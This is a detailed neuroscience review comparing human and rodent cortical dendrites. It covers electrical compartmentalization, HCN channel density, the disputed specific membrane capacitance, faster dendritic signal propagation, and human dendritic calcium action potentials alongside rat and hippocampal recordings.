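
Together, the two experiments suggest that bursts in rat neurons depend on a loop in which backpropagating action potentials and dendritic spikes reinforce each other. Interrupting either part of the loop made a rat neuron behave more like a human one. The experiments are stronger evidence than a comparison between species because the researchers changed one thing and observed the result in the same cell.

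The six recordings don't prove that human and rat channels are identical, because so small a sample could easily miss a moderate difference between the clamped rat spikes and the human ones. A clamped soma also absorbs current, which should lower the dendrite's input resistance, whereas human dendrites have a high input resistance. The clamp therefore reproduced the weak electrical coupling between the two ends of a human neuron but not all of the neuron's electrical properties.

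### Ion channels spread over a longer dendrite

To find out how length and channels interact, the researchers built a simplified computer model of a rat neuron with a soma, a short axon and a 500 µm apical trunk that split into a tuft. They then made the apical dendrite 2.5 times as long, which moved the first fork to 1,250 µm from the soma.

A longer dendrite could have the same number of ion channels as a shorter one or proportionally more, so the researchers simulated both cases. In the "stretched" model, the total number of channels stayed the same, so their density fell to 40% of the original. In the "scaled" model, the density stayed the same and the total rose 2.5-fold.

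Only the stretched model behaved like the human neurons. Its dendritic spikes did not trigger action potentials at the soma, and its somatic action potentials did not set off distal spikes. In the scaled model, spikes at each end could still trigger spikes at the other. Greater length explains why a steady voltage arrives weaker in the recordings, but in the model it did not prevent this triggering as long as the number of channels grew with the dendrite.

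The stretched model implies that human dendrites have fewer channels per unit of membrane, and the researchers tested this directly for one type, the HCN channel. HCN channels open when the voltage drops below its resting level and let positive current into the cell. After recording from a distal dendrite, the researchers slowly withdrew the pipette to pull off a small patch of membrane, then measured the current through its HCN channels. They used pipettes of the same size for both species.

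The median current was 13.1 pA in rats and 4.6 pA in humans. The human value is 35% of the rat value, close to the 40% that a 2.5-fold stretch would produce. Sparser channels also explain the higher input resistance, since less current leaks through the membrane.

The match is good evidence for the model, but HCN channels do not themselves produce dendritic spikes, and the researchers did not measure the density of the sodium and calcium channels that do. MIT News' *Electrical properties of dendrites help explain our brain’s unique computing power* states that human and rat dendrites have the same number of channels, but the researchers did not count them. The stretched model assumes that the totals are equal, and the HCN measurements support that assumption for one channel type.

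Research on mice gives another reason not to attribute everything to length. Galloni, Laffere and Rancz (2020), in *Apical length governs computational diversity of layer 5 pyramidal neurons*, compared large layer 5 neurons from two visual areas of the mouse. The apical trunks averaged 409 µm in the primary visual cortex and 313 µm in the secondary visual cortex. When the researchers combined an action potential at the soma with synaptic input near the tuft, 10 of 21 neurons from the primary area fired a burst, compared with 1 of 18 from the secondary area. In these mouse neurons, greater length was associated with stronger coupling between soma and dendrite. Length explained only about 15% of the variation in a related measure of dendritic excitability, so other differences between the cells probably matter too.

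Their simulations suggest that a backpropagating action potential broadens as it travels, giving it more time to charge the tuft and trigger a calcium spike. This works only if the trunk has enough sodium channels to keep the action potential from fading. Galloni and colleagues discuss the human neurons as an apparent exception and suggest that the channels may be too sparse, or that the dendrite may be so long that the signal fades too much for further broadening to help.

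### More computation or less influence

Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues suggest that isolation could let a single neuron perform more computation, because more regions of the dendrite could work as separate subunits. Mark Harnett, a senior author of the study, told MIT News that compartmentalization makes these regions "a little bit more independent". Fişek and Häusser also wrote that isolation could make computations in remote dendrites more independent. Shapira and colleagues cite the layer 5 recordings alongside evidence that human layer 2/3 neurons have more compartments than the same neurons in rats. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* raises the possibility that the distal apical dendrite forms a separate computational unit.

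The same measurements could also mean that distant inputs have little effect on what the neuron does. On this interpretation, the dendrites became longer as the cortex became thicker, and the neuron did not fully compensate. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that maintaining distant synapses would then use energy for little benefit. They leave open whether the isolation is an advantage or a defect that the brain has to correct. In a living brain, the pattern of synaptic input might make up for the extra length, as might chemicals that adjust the excitability of neurons.

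Isolation can also raise the voltage at a distant synapse while reducing the voltage that reaches the soma. Kelly, Döngi and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic shaft constrictions shape synaptic integration in neurons*, describe short, very narrow stretches of dendrite in mice and in human layer 2/3 neurons. When they added one to seven of these constrictions to a simple simulated neuron, the voltage at a distant synapse rose by 10% to 49%, because current could not escape as easily, and the voltage reaching the soma fell by 1.4% to 14%. Human layer 5 dendrites show a similar trade-off, although its cause is different.

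The recordings provide better evidence for a loss of influence than for a gain in computation. They directly show that distant currents and near-threshold dendritic spikes have a weak effect on the soma in a slice. They don't show that a human neuron has more subunits than a rat neuron, which would require its branches to be more isolated from one another. A longer trunk separates the whole tuft from the soma without dividing the tuft into more parts, and the recordings measured how voltage travels along the apical dendrite, not how it spreads between neighboring branches of the tuft.

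The tuft may still be useful despite its weak effect on the soma in these experiments. The researchers injected current at one site at a time, so they did not test whether distant input could change the neuron's output by arriving together with an action potential, as it does in many rodent neurons. Fişek and Häusser note that dendritic spikes may also help strengthen or weaken nearby synapses. A spike could do this without reaching the soma, and so affect how the neuron responds later even if it has no immediate effect on firing.

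Recordings from living mice show why dendrites that are electrically isolated in a slice may not act independently in a working brain. In *Widespread and Highly Correlated Somato-dendritic Activity in Cortical Layer 5 Neurons* (Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues, 2019), several of the same researchers used calcium imaging to follow the soma and dendrites of layer 5 neurons almost simultaneously, and found that their activity was closely correlated. *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons* (Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort, 2019) reports a similar result in awake mice. Most calcium signals in the tuft were widespread and occurred together with signals in the trunk and soma, although signals became less frequent farther from the soma.

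These results suggest that the mouse tuft usually acts together with the rest of the cell, although individual branches could still perform separate computations, because calcium imaging can miss small local events. The human tuft might act more independently because it is electrically farther from the soma, or it might just respond less often when the soma fires. Distinguishing these possibilities would require recording from several branches of the same human neuron while it receives realistic input.

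## Measurements of membrane properties and signal speed

Researchers disagree about whether the membranes of human neurons store less charge than those of rodents. Eyal and colleagues reported a specific membrane capacitance of about 0.5 µF/cm² in human layer 2/3 neurons, half the usual value, in *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons*. Two later groups measured 0.9 to 1.0 µF/cm² in larger samples. Whichever value is right, signals travel faster near the soma in human upper-layer dendrites than in rat ones, and the main reason may be the size of the basal dendrites.

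### Two ways to measure capacitance

Capacitance determines how much a given charge changes the voltage. Halving the capacitance doubles the initial voltage change produced by the same brief synaptic current.

Eyal and colleagues first estimated membrane capacitance by fitting computer models to the responses of six human neurons. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 µF/cm², compared with an average of 1.09 in four mouse neurons fitted the same way. This method depends on the tracing of the cell, because the recording shows roughly how much charge the whole neuron stores, and the modelers divide that by its membrane area. If they overestimate dendrite thickness or spine area, the capacitance comes out too low. When the researchers simulated such errors, the typical uncertainty was about 40%, enough to raise an estimate of 0.47 to 0.66 but not to 1.

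The nucleated-patch method avoids the dendrites altogether. The experimenter attaches a pipette to the soma, applies gentle suction and slowly withdraws it, which pulls out the nucleus wrapped in a piece of cell membrane. The result is a nearly round ball about 10 µm across. An amplifier then changes the voltage by 5 millivolts hundreds of times, and the experimenter averages the brief currents that charge the membrane. The specific capacitance is

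Cm = τ (1/Rs + 1/Rp) / A, with A = (π/4)(a + b)²

where τ is the time constant with which the charging current decays, Rs is the series resistance between the amplifier and the inside of the patch, Rp is the resistance of the patch membrane, and a and b are the longest and shortest diameters of the ball. The pipette stores some charge too, which the experimenter has to measure separately and subtract.

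Specific membrane capacitance averaged 0.51 µF/cm² in five human patches and 0.83 µF/cm² in seven mouse patches. The best evidence for the low human value is that two very different methods, patch measurements and neuron models, agreed on it. But the sample was small, with the six modeled neurons coming from two patients and the five patches from three others.

### What a low capacitance would change

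Eyal and colleagues simulated one of their human neurons with a membrane capacitance of 0.45 µF/cm² and again with 0.9 µF/cm² to see how the lower value would affect its signals. At the lower value, an EPSP from a remote synapse was 84% to 93% larger at the soma. The peak of an EPSP from the tuft reached the soma in 20 milliseconds, compared with 39 milliseconds at the higher value.

The lower capacitance also made the cell easier to fire. When the researchers simultaneously activated synapses scattered at random over the dendrites, about 100 synapses gave the cell a 50% chance of firing at the low capacitance, compared with about 170 at the high one. Action potentials also traveled about 65% faster at the low capacitance along a simulated axon without myelin, the insulation around many axons. This simulation assumed that axon membrane has the same low capacitance as the soma.

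These figures show what a human neuron would lose if its capacitance rose and nothing else changed, so they do not compare human and rodent neurons. In the simulation, the researchers kept the membrane resistance fixed, so doubling the capacitance also doubled the membrane time constant, from 17.5 to 35 milliseconds. In the same study, real neurons of both species had time constants of about 16 milliseconds, because the higher resistance of the fitted human membranes offset their lower capacitance.

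### Contrary measurements

Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found no species difference in membrane capacitance in layer 5 patches, which fits their finding that brief signals faded over similar distances in human and rat dendrites. All 16 of their human patches came from one patient. In *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites*, Oláh and colleagues measured capacitance in layer 2/3, where the low value was first reported. The table gives average capacitances in µF/cm², with the number of cells in parentheses.

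| Study | Layer and method | Human | Rodent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyal and colleagues | Layer 2/3, model fits | 0.47 (6) | 1.09 (4 mouse) |
| Eyal and colleagues | Layer 2/3, patches | 0.51 (5) | 0.83 (7 mouse) |
| Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues | Layer 5, patches | 0.90 (16) | 0.87 (28 rat) |
| Oláh and colleagues | Layer 2/3, patches | 0.99 (19) | 1.09 (20 rat) |
| Oláh and colleagues | Layer 2/3, model fits | 0.70 (5) | 1.11 (4 rat) |

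The difference in capacitance between the human and rat patches in layer 2/3 was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.0615). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.22, so human capacitance could be up to a fifth lower than rat capacitance, but not half as large. Oláh and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Gooch and colleagues that found no species difference in layer 2/3.

Membrane thickness doesn't support a large difference in capacitance either. A membrane's capacitance is its permittivity, a measure of how well the material stores electrical energy, divided by its thickness, so halving the capacitance would require twice the thickness or half the permittivity. Using an electron microscope, Oláh and colleagues measured an average thickness of 4.27 nanometers in human dendrites and 4.12 in rat dendrites, a difference that would lower the capacitance by only about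 4%. Eyal and colleagues had also found similar thicknesses in humans and mice, and suggested that human membranes contain a different mix of lipids, but did not test this.

### Why the results might differ

The specific capacitance of human patches differs by almost 0.5 µF/cm² between the two layer 2/3 studies. This is more than twice the standard deviation within either group, so chance is unlikely to explain it. An error in measuring patch size would have to be large to explain it. Because area grows with the square of the diameter, the experimenters would have had to overestimate the diameters by 41%, or about 3 µm for patches of this size, to turn a true value of 1 µF/cm² into 0.5.

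The two groups of patients might really have differed. Eyal and colleagues used temporal cortex from people with epilepsy who were taking various drugs, while Oláh and colleagues used tissue from several parts of the cortex. Age is a less likely explanation, because models of monkey neurons suggest that capacitance falls with age, but the patients in the later study were older on average.

The patch evidence favors a capacitance near the usual value, because 35 human patches from two laboratories support it and only five, from one laboratory, contradict it. The model fits are harder to explain, since even the group that measured 0.99 in patches got 0.70 from models of whole neurons. Spines could account for part of this gap. The modelers assumed that spines multiply dendritic membrane area by 1.9 in humans and 1.5 in rats, and a fit mostly determines the product of this factor and the capacitance.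 With the rat factor, the human estimate would rise to roughly 0.89. One reason to doubt that human spines add so much more membrane is that electron microscopy has found fewer synapses per micrometer of dendrite in humans than in mice.

The dispute matters for other simulations because Eyal and colleagues put their six cells in a public database, and any model that reuses those cells unchanged has a capacitance of about 0.5. The models by Oláh and colleagues use either 1 for both species or the values fitted to each cell, which are between 0.60 and 0.85 for the human cells.

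### H-channels in the upper layers

HCN channels, or h-channels, could also bias the fits. In layer 5, human dendrites had only about a third as much HCN current per patch as rat dendrites. In the upper layers, however, *h-Channels Contribute to Divergent Intrinsic Membrane Properties* (Kalmbach et al., 2018) found that h-channels play a much larger part in human neurons than in mouse neurons.

H-channels let positive current in at rest, which makes the resting voltage less negative. Oláh and colleagues measured an average resting voltage of −64 millivolts in human layer 2/3 neurons and −70 millivolts in rat ones. A drug that blocks h-channels made the resting voltage significantly more negative in the human cells but not in the rat cells.

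H-channels also oppose slow changes in voltage, which shortens EPSPs and gives successive ones less time to add up. Shapira and colleagues describe a simulation by Kalmbach's group in which 1,000 synapses along the apical dendrite stimulated a human neuron. With h-channels present, more theta-range input (around 4 to 8 Hz) reached the soma. The group also suggested that h-channels could make a neuron respond more to inputs that arrive together and less to the average level of input.

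Fitting a model without h-channels may give the wrong membrane capacitance, because the capacitance is adjusted to reproduce the channels' effect. When Eyal and colleagues added h-channels at the density found in rat layer 5, their capacitance estimate for one cell rose from 0.45 to 0.76 µF/cm². They still preferred the lower value because the model with h-channels poorly fitted the first few milliseconds of the response, which depend mainly on capacitance. This reason for leaving out h-channels is weaker for the fits by Oláh and colleagues, who also left them out but used longer current steps, which give the channels more time to act.

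### How fast signals travel

Longer branches should delay communication between neurons unless signals travel faster along them. To measure this delay, Oláh and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected layer 2/3 neurons, made one fire and timed the start of the EPSP in the other. The delay averaged 1.11 milliseconds in 17 human pairs and 1.13 milliseconds in 19 rat pairs. They also traced the shortest route from soma to soma in five human and six rat pairs, which averaged 402 µm in humans and 260 µm in rats.

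Slicing leaves swellings large enough to patch at the cut ends of axons. In recordings from these swellings, action potentials traveled at 0.85 meters per second in both species, so faster axons did not explain the equal delays.

Signals traveled faster in human dendrites than in rat dendrites. The researchers placed one pipette on the soma and another on the apical dendrite, about 150 µm away, and timed signals in both directions. Backpropagating action potentials averaged 0.344 meters per second in 62 human neurons and 0.233 in 46 rat neurons. Artificial EPSPs traveling toward the soma were slower than the action potentials, at 0.093 meters per second in humans and 0.074 in rats, which made them 26% faster in humans.

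These averages do not fully explain the equal delays. The dendritic part of the route was 52% longer in the human pairs, so a 26% higher speed makes up for only about half of the extra distance, and the axonal part was longer too. Dividing the traced distances by the measured speeds gives travel times of about 1.7 milliseconds for humans and 1.3 for rats. Both are longer than the delays the researchers recorded, even before adding the time the synapse takes. One likely reason is that a passive signal travels fastest near its origin, so an average over 150 µm underestimates the speed over a shorter distance.

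The researchers also tested whether ion channels cause the difference in speed. Blocking h-channels slowed backpropagating action potentials slightly but not significantly, and they still traveled faster in human dendrites. In another experiment, the researchers blocked sodium channels, calcium channels and NMDA receptors, then used voltage clamp to impose an action potential waveform on the soma. The signal slowed by more than half in both species. It was still more than twice as fast in human dendrites, at 0.184 against 0.076 meters per second, but with eight cells per species this difference was not significant (p = 0.066).

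Oláh and colleagues concluded that channels play only a minor role in the species difference, but their samples were too small to establish that. In a report published with *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites*, a reviewer wrote that a contribution from active membrane properties could not be excluded.

### The effect of large basal dendrites

In a long passive cable, the peak of a signal settles to a speed of

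v = 2λ/τ

The length constant λ of 707 µm and membrane time constant τ of 15 milliseconds from the earlier cable example give a speed of 0.094 meters per second, close to the measured speed of human EPSPs. Thicker dendrites should conduct faster, but the human dendrites between the pipettes were only 12% thicker than the rat ones, which would raise the speed by about 6%.

To look for another cause, Oláh and colleagues built models of five human and four rat neurons and gave them all the same membrane properties. Over the distances covered by the recordings, simulated EPSPs still traveled faster in the human cells, averaging 0.08 meters per second compared with 0.05 in the rat cells. The difference remained after the researchers corrected for dendritic thickness.

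They then replaced the basal dendrites of every cell with those of one rat neuron. This lowered the average speed in human cells to 0.06 meters per second, and the species no longer differed significantly. Giving rat cells human basal dendrites sped up their EPSPs. Human basal dendrites had about 2.6 times as much membrane area as rat ones in these models, so they draw more current away from the soma, which makes the voltage there peak sooner but at a lower value.

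Rall's cable theory describes this effect. After a brief input, the voltage at any point in a passive neuron is a sum of decaying terms:

V(t) = c₀e^(−t/τ₀) + c₁e^(−t/τ₁) + c₂e^(−t/τ₂) + …

The slowest time constant, τ₀, is the membrane time constant and describes charge leaking out of the cell. The others describe charge spreading within it. The more dendrite is attached to the soma, the faster the charge spreads. Rall measured this dendritic load as the input conductance of the dendrites divided by that of the soma. Shapira and colleagues calculated a ratio of 40.2 for one human layer 2/3 neuron and 19.6 for one from a mouse.

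Swapping in rat basal dendrites gave a less clear result when the modelers used membrane properties fitted to each cell. The human cells still averaged 0.08 meters per second after the swap, against 0.05 for the rat cells. This difference was not significant (p = 0.2), but with nine cells only a large difference would have been. Membrane properties may therefore matter more than the first set of simulations suggests.

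Faster conduction only partly compensates for the greater length of human dendrites. In the models with identical membranes, the longest delay from an apical branch to the soma was about 25 milliseconds in human cells and 13 in rat cells.

### Sharper action potentials

Goriounova and colleagues suggested that large dendrites make an action potential start more abruptly. Eyal, Mansvelder and colleagues had already simulated this effect in *Dendrites impact the encoding capabilities of the axon* (2014). According to Shapira and colleagues, the model was a soma with an axon and passive dendrites of different lengths. The longer the dendrites, the more steeply the voltage rose at the start of an action potential in the axon.

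This happens because the first part of the rise is mostly passive. If a steady current enters a round cell with no dendrites, the voltage reaches 63% of its final value after one membrane time constant. In an infinitely long cable, the voltage at the point where the current enters reaches 84% in the same time, because charge also spreads along the cable. Large dendrites make the start of the axon behave more like the cable.

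According to Shapira and colleagues, human layer 2/3 neurons can follow input that changes up to 400 to 600 times per second, compared with 100 to 200 in rats. The steeper onset may explain this difference. The 2014 simulations suggest that dendritic size alone could produce the human advantage, although the review also cites evidence that human sodium channels help keep action potentials fast.

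## Recordings of calcium action potentials in layer 2/3 dendrites

In 2020, Gidon and colleagues reported a kind of dendritic spike in human layer 2/3 neurons that nobody had described in the cortex of another mammal. They named it the dendritic calcium action potential, or dCaAP. It depends on calcium channels. It is largest when the input is just strong enough to trigger it, and it shrinks as the input gets stronger. All the human recordings of it come from one laboratory, and the evidence that rodents lack it is weak.

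### Fading along the apical dendrite

The researchers recorded from 52 apical dendrites in tissue from 30 patients, with one pipette on the dendrite and another on the soma. The somas lay about 850 µm below the pia on average, and the apical dendrites reached layer 1.

A steady voltage faded with a length constant of 195 µm when traveling toward the soma (23 recordings) and 475 µm when traveling away from it (34 recordings). Backpropagating action potentials faded over 290 µm (31 recordings).

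With a length constant of 195 µm, a voltage halves about every 135 µm. In the thick human layer 5 dendrites that Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues studied, it halved over 456 µm. Only about 1% of a steady voltage would cross the 850 µm from the pia to a layer 2/3 soma. This figure is extrapolated from a simple exponential curve, but an input near the top of the dendrite clearly can't do much at the soma without voltage-dependent channels.

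Action potentials from the soma also spread poorly to the top of the dendrite. The researchers triggered trains of ten and used a calcium dye to see how far they traveled. At 50 per second, they caused no calcium influx in the distal apical dendrite (18 cells). At 200 per second, the calcium signal spread through most of the dendrite but was much weaker in the tuft (13 cells). Rodent layer 2/3 neurons behave similarly.

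### A spike that starts in the dendrite

To look for spikes that might make up for this fading, the researchers injected a steady current into the dendrite. At sites an average of 170 µm from the soma, the soma fired first and the action potential traveled back to the dendritic pipette. Farther out, at an average of 323 µm, the dendrite often fired by itself. In 27 of 39 cells, it fired a train of two or more spikes, at an average of 4.6 per second. The other 12 produced a single spike just after the current began.

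Across 32 cells, these spikes had an average amplitude of 43.8 millivolts (range 13 to 67) and an average width at half height of 4.4 milliseconds (range 2.6 to 8). They rose gradually, without the abrupt onset of a backpropagating action potential. They were also far briefer than the calcium spikes of rodent layer 5 neurons, and the researchers never saw such long events in the human layer 2/3 cells.

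Backpropagating action potentials became smaller with distance from the soma, but dCaAPs did not (28 cells). The researchers took this as a sign that dCaAPs start at different places in different cells and also differ from cell to cell.

The sodium channel blocker tetrodotoxin did not stop the spikes in any of the four cells tested. In case some sodium channels resisted the drug, the researchers also replaced the sodium around one of those cells with a larger ion that passes poorly through the channels, and the dendrite still fired. Cadmium, which blocks calcium channels, abolished the spikes in five cells, and the spikes returned in three of them after the researchers washed it out.

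These tests show that the spike needs calcium channels and can start without sodium channels. They don't show whether sodium channels normally make the spike bigger, because the researchers did not report its size in the same cell before and after tetrodotoxin. Cadmium blocks several types of calcium channel, so the experiment doesn't show which of them the spike needs.

In another experiment, the researchers timed an action potential from the soma to reach the dendrite during a dCaAP. The combined voltage was close to the sum of the two. Two ordinary action potentials that meet on a nerve fiber usually cancel each other, because the sodium channels behind each one cannot reopen immediately. The addition seen here fits the idea that different channels produce the two events.

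### Effects on the soma

In 17 of 37 cells, dCaAPs triggered action potentials at the soma, while in the other 20 they stayed in the apical dendrite. The recording sites in those 20 cells were farther from the soma on average (335 µm compared with 265 µm), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

When a dCaAP affected the soma, it triggered only a single action potential, never a burst like those that calcium spikes trigger in rodent layer 5 neurons. Some action potentials followed the dCaAP immediately, but in 11 of the 17 cells some came after a delay of 22 to 117 milliseconds, with an average of 54. Most dendrites that produced delayed action potentials also produced immediate ones, so the delay is probably not a fixed property of the cell.

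Fading helps explain why so many dCaAPs had no effect. With a length constant of 195 µm, about 19% of a steady voltage would reach the soma from a site 323 µm away. A 44-millivolt spike at that site would therefore raise the voltage at the soma by at most about 8 millivolts, and probably less because the spike is brief.

### Smaller spikes from stronger input

The dCaAP has an unusual activation function, the curve that relates input strength to response size. It shrinks as the input gets stronger, whereas NMDA spikes and the calcium spikes of layer 5 neurons grow. Action potentials at the soma have an almost flat curve above threshold, and in these human cells their amplitude barely changed as the researchers increased the current.

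The researchers measured this in 12 dendrites whose spikes did not trigger the soma, so that backpropagating action potentials could not distort the result. For each dendrite, they found the rheobase, which here is the smallest current that triggers a dCaAP, and then measured the first spike at increasing currents. An exponential curve fitted the results:

A(I) = A₀ e^(−(I/I₀ − 1)/0.39)

Here, I is the injected current, I₀ is the rheobase, A₀ is the amplitude at rheobase and 0.39 is the average decay constant. If the curve falls to zero, a current 27% above rheobase would halve a 44-millivolt spike to 22 millivolts, and a current of twice the rheobase would leave about 8% of it, or about 3 millivolts. The spikes widened as they shrank, but not enough to keep their area constant.

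Random variation between spikes is unlikely to explain the drop. Among repeated dCaAPs near threshold, the standard deviation of the amplitude averaged only about 12% of the mean (17 dendrites). Thresholds and decay constants did differ between dendrites, so the same input pattern could have opposite effects on two neurons.

Shorter inputs had a similar effect. In one recording, the researchers injected a current that rose over about 20 milliseconds and decayed over about 80, to imitate a volley of synaptic input. As they increased the current, the dCaAPs shrank and the soma stopped firing. The damping is therefore less likely to be an artifact of long, steady currents. But every dCaAP in the study came from current injected through a pipette at one point, whereas real synapses would deliver current at many points and change the membrane's resistance.

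The evidence that this damping affects the neuron's output is more limited. In one cell, currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes injected into the dendrite 417 µm from the soma made the soma fire, while smaller and larger currents did not. When the researchers injected current directly into the soma of the same cell, more current produced more firing, as usual. They saw firing fall with stronger dendritic current in only four of the 12 cells whose repeated dCaAPs could make the soma fire.

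The 12 dendrites used to measure the activation function are also different from these 12 cells, because their dCaAPs did not make the soma fire. The curve is therefore good evidence about voltage in the dendrite, but the evidence that a human neuron gives less output when its dendrite receives more input comes from four cells.

### A proposed mechanism

The dCaAP shrinks as its input gets stronger, so some process must increasingly oppose it. Gidon and colleagues proposed that calcium channels start the spike and that potassium channels similar to BK channels limit it. BK channels open in response to both raised voltage and calcium inside the cell, and they let potassium out, which lowers the voltage again.

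The researchers tested the idea in a computer model of one small piece of dendrite with calcium channels that open at high voltages, BK-like channels, leak channels and a pump that removes calcium. They took the equations from earlier models of other neurons (cerebellar Purkinje cells, for the BK-like channel) and changed only how quickly that channel's gates open and close.

The model reproduced the amplitude, width and slow rise of the dCaAP, and its spikes became smaller as the current increased. This damping occurred only when the BK-like channel responded to both calcium and voltage. It was stronger with a slower pump and weaker with a faster one. This suggests that calcium left over from one spike helps the potassium channels cut the next one short.

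The model's first spike in each train remained large, and the researchers noted that they had left out the additional mechanism that would reduce it. This is an important failure because they had measured the activation function from the first spike in each recording. Calcium from earlier spikes cannot explain why that spike is small, so the model explains the damping of later spikes better than it explains the effect in the published curve.

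No experiment in the study tested the mechanism directly. The obvious test would be to block BK channels in a human dendrite and see whether strong input still shrinks the spike. Until someone does this, the model shows only that known channel types could produce most of the behavior.

Later work makes it more plausible that human layer 2/3 dendrites have what calcium action potentials require. Szöts, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial characterization of backpropagating action potential-evoked Ca2+ signals*, studied which calcium channels open in these dendrites. They triggered one or three action potentials at the soma and measured the resulting calcium signals in 43 neurons from 34 patients. The signals were largest 50 to 100 µm from the soma and declined farther away. In rodents, the peak is at about 100 µm.

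They then applied calcium channel blockers. Cadmium, which blocks most types of calcium channel, reduced the signal by about 70%. Blocking the L, N, R or T type separately also reduced it, so all four probably contribute. Around the peak, blocking the N type had the largest effect, reducing the signal by 36%, compared with 20% to 29% for the others. Blocking the T type also reduced the signal beyond 100 µm.

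The result for N-type channels could matter for the BK hypothesis. The editorial *Paradigm shifts and innovations in cellular neuroscience* describes work by Blömer and colleagues on the apical dendrites of layer 5 neurons, where calcium entering through N-type channels rapidly activated BK channels and made the cell less excitable. If the same happens in human layer 2/3 dendrites, it could limit a dCaAP by the mechanism assumed in the model.

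This argument is still indirect. The N-type result comes from only two human cells, with several measurement sites in each, and the drugs are not perfectly selective. Szöts and colleagues also made most of their measurements within 150 µm of the soma, closer than the usual recording sites for dCaAPs. They did not inject current into the dendrites, so their experiments neither confirm nor contradict that dCaAPs exist.

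### The comparison with rats

For their comparison with rodents, Gidon and colleagues relied on an earlier study rather than recording from rodent neurons themselves. In *Dendritic Spikes in Apical Dendrites of Neocortical Layer 2/3 Pyramidal Neurons* (2007), Larkum, Waters and colleagues had recorded from the soma and apical dendrite of layer 2/3 neurons in rats. Matthew Larkum was a leading author of both studies.

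Steady voltages faded less in the rat cells, with a length constant of 302 µm toward the soma. The rat somas were also only 421 µm below the pia. By the same extrapolation used for the human cells, about 25% of a steady voltage at the pia would reach the soma, compared with 1% in humans. A dendritic spike would therefore be more useful in a human neuron.

When the researchers injected current into the rat dendrites for 400 milliseconds, the soma nearly always fired first, and a dendritic spike occurred alone at threshold in only three of 36 cells. The human dendrites, which fire trains of dCaAPs, look much more excitable. According to Gidon and colleagues, a steady current evokes at most one dendritic spike in rats, at the start of the response. That limit may be slightly too strict, because in one rat cell a somewhat larger current produced a second dendritic spike before the soma began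 to fire.

The contrast between rat and human dendrites is much smaller with brief input. Larkum and colleagues also injected currents shaped like a single EPSP, and at sites more than about 170 µm from the soma these typically triggered a spike in the dendrite first. The spikes were about 2.6 milliseconds wide, and in the one cell where the researchers imaged calcium during an isolated spike, a large amount entered the dendrite. They concluded that both sodium and calcium currents were involved. *Spread of dendritic excitation in layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons* (1999) had already found in living rats that current injected into these dendrites could cause large calcium signals. Rat layer 2/3 dendrites can therefore produce their own spikes, and they differ from human dendrites mainly in how they respond to sustained current.

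The rat and human neurons also differed in age and cortical area, not only in species. The rats were four to six weeks old and the patients 15 to 68 years old. The rat neurons came from the somatosensory cortex, whereas most of the human neurons came from the temporal lobe. Age could matter a good deal. Larkum and colleagues pointed out that ferret layer 2/3 neurons burst repeatedly only after four months of age, and that this bursting depends on the calcium concentration in the fluid. They suggested that similar conditions might explain why they saw no such bursting in their rats.

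The rat study also did not measure an activation function like the human one, so its recordings cannot show whether rat dendritic spikes shrink with stronger input. Fişek and Häusser noted that the human spikes resemble both the layer 2/3 spikes in rats and calcium spikes in the rodent cerebellum, with some important differences, and they called for experiments that apply identical protocols to both species. In a news item from ECN Berlin, a neuroscience center, Larkum said that the dendritic activity might be unusually complex in humans, unusually simple in rodents or something in between.

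### Sodium spikes in human dendrites

Gooch and colleagues (2022) later compared humans and rats directly in *High-fidelity dendritic sodium spike generation in human layer 2/3 neocortical pyramidal neurons*. They recorded from the soma and apical dendrites of layer 2/3 neurons in the temporal cortex. In both species, excitatory input to the dendrite triggered spikes carried by sodium channels over a wide range of input strengths, and these spikes traveled reliably toward the soma.

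Gooch and colleagues concluded that human and rat neurons share the same basic mechanism, but that the larger and more complex human dendrites have more room for such spikes, which increases what the neuron can compute. On this account the difference is only one of quantity, whereas the dCaAP would be a qualitative difference if rats really lack it.

The two human studies reach different conclusions about which spike is typical and how it responds to stronger input. A review, *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, contrasts their conclusions and calls for further research. The conclusions could both be correct for the cells recorded, because dendrites can produce more than one kind of spike, and which kind appears depends partly on how they are stimulated. The 2022 study has the better design for comparing species because it used the same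 cortical region in both, but it does not explain the spikes that persisted under tetrodotoxin in the 2020 recordings.

### Similar spikes in the rodent hippocampus

The closest match to the dCaAP outside humans comes from the rat hippocampus. Magó, Kis and colleagues (2021), in *Distinct dendritic Ca2+ spike forms produce opposing input-output transformations*, recorded from the dendrites of pyramidal neurons in the CA3 region. About half of the dendrites produced fast calcium spikes that began without an action potential from the soma.

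These spikes also became smaller as the current increased, with a decay constant of 0.47, close to the human value of 0.39. In 6 of 12 dendrites, stronger current made the spikes less likely to trigger an action potential. As in the human cells, a single dendritic spike never triggered more than one action potential. The table compares the averages from the three sets of recordings.

| | Human layer 2/3 | Rat layer 2/3 | Rat hippocampus (CA3) |
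|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Gidon and colleagues | Larkum and colleagues | Magó and colleagues |
| Cells with dendritic spikes under steady current | 27 of 39 fired trains, the rest one spike | 3 of 36 fired an isolated spike at threshold | 53% of 70 fired fast calcium spikes |
| Amplitude | 43.8 mV | 20.7 mV | 25.4 mV |
| Width | 4.4 ms | 2.6 ms | 6.4 ms |
| Decay constant (in units of threshold current) | 0.39 | Not reported | 0.47 |
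| Effect of tetrodotoxin | Spikes persisted | Not reported | Amplitude fell by 70% |

The amplitudes in the table are only roughly comparable. For the rat layer 2/3 cells, the researchers used brief currents and subtracted the voltage that these currents would have produced without a spike.

In CA3 dendrites, tetrodotoxin reduced the average amplitude of the fast spikes from 26.9 to 8.2 millivolts (17 cells) but did not abolish them. A small calcium spike normally recruits sodium channels, which make it larger and sharper. Human dCaAPs might work the same way, since the 2020 study reports only that they survived the drug, not whether they shrank. Such a hybrid spike could help reconcile the two human studies. Measuring the same human spike before and after tetrodotoxin would test this.

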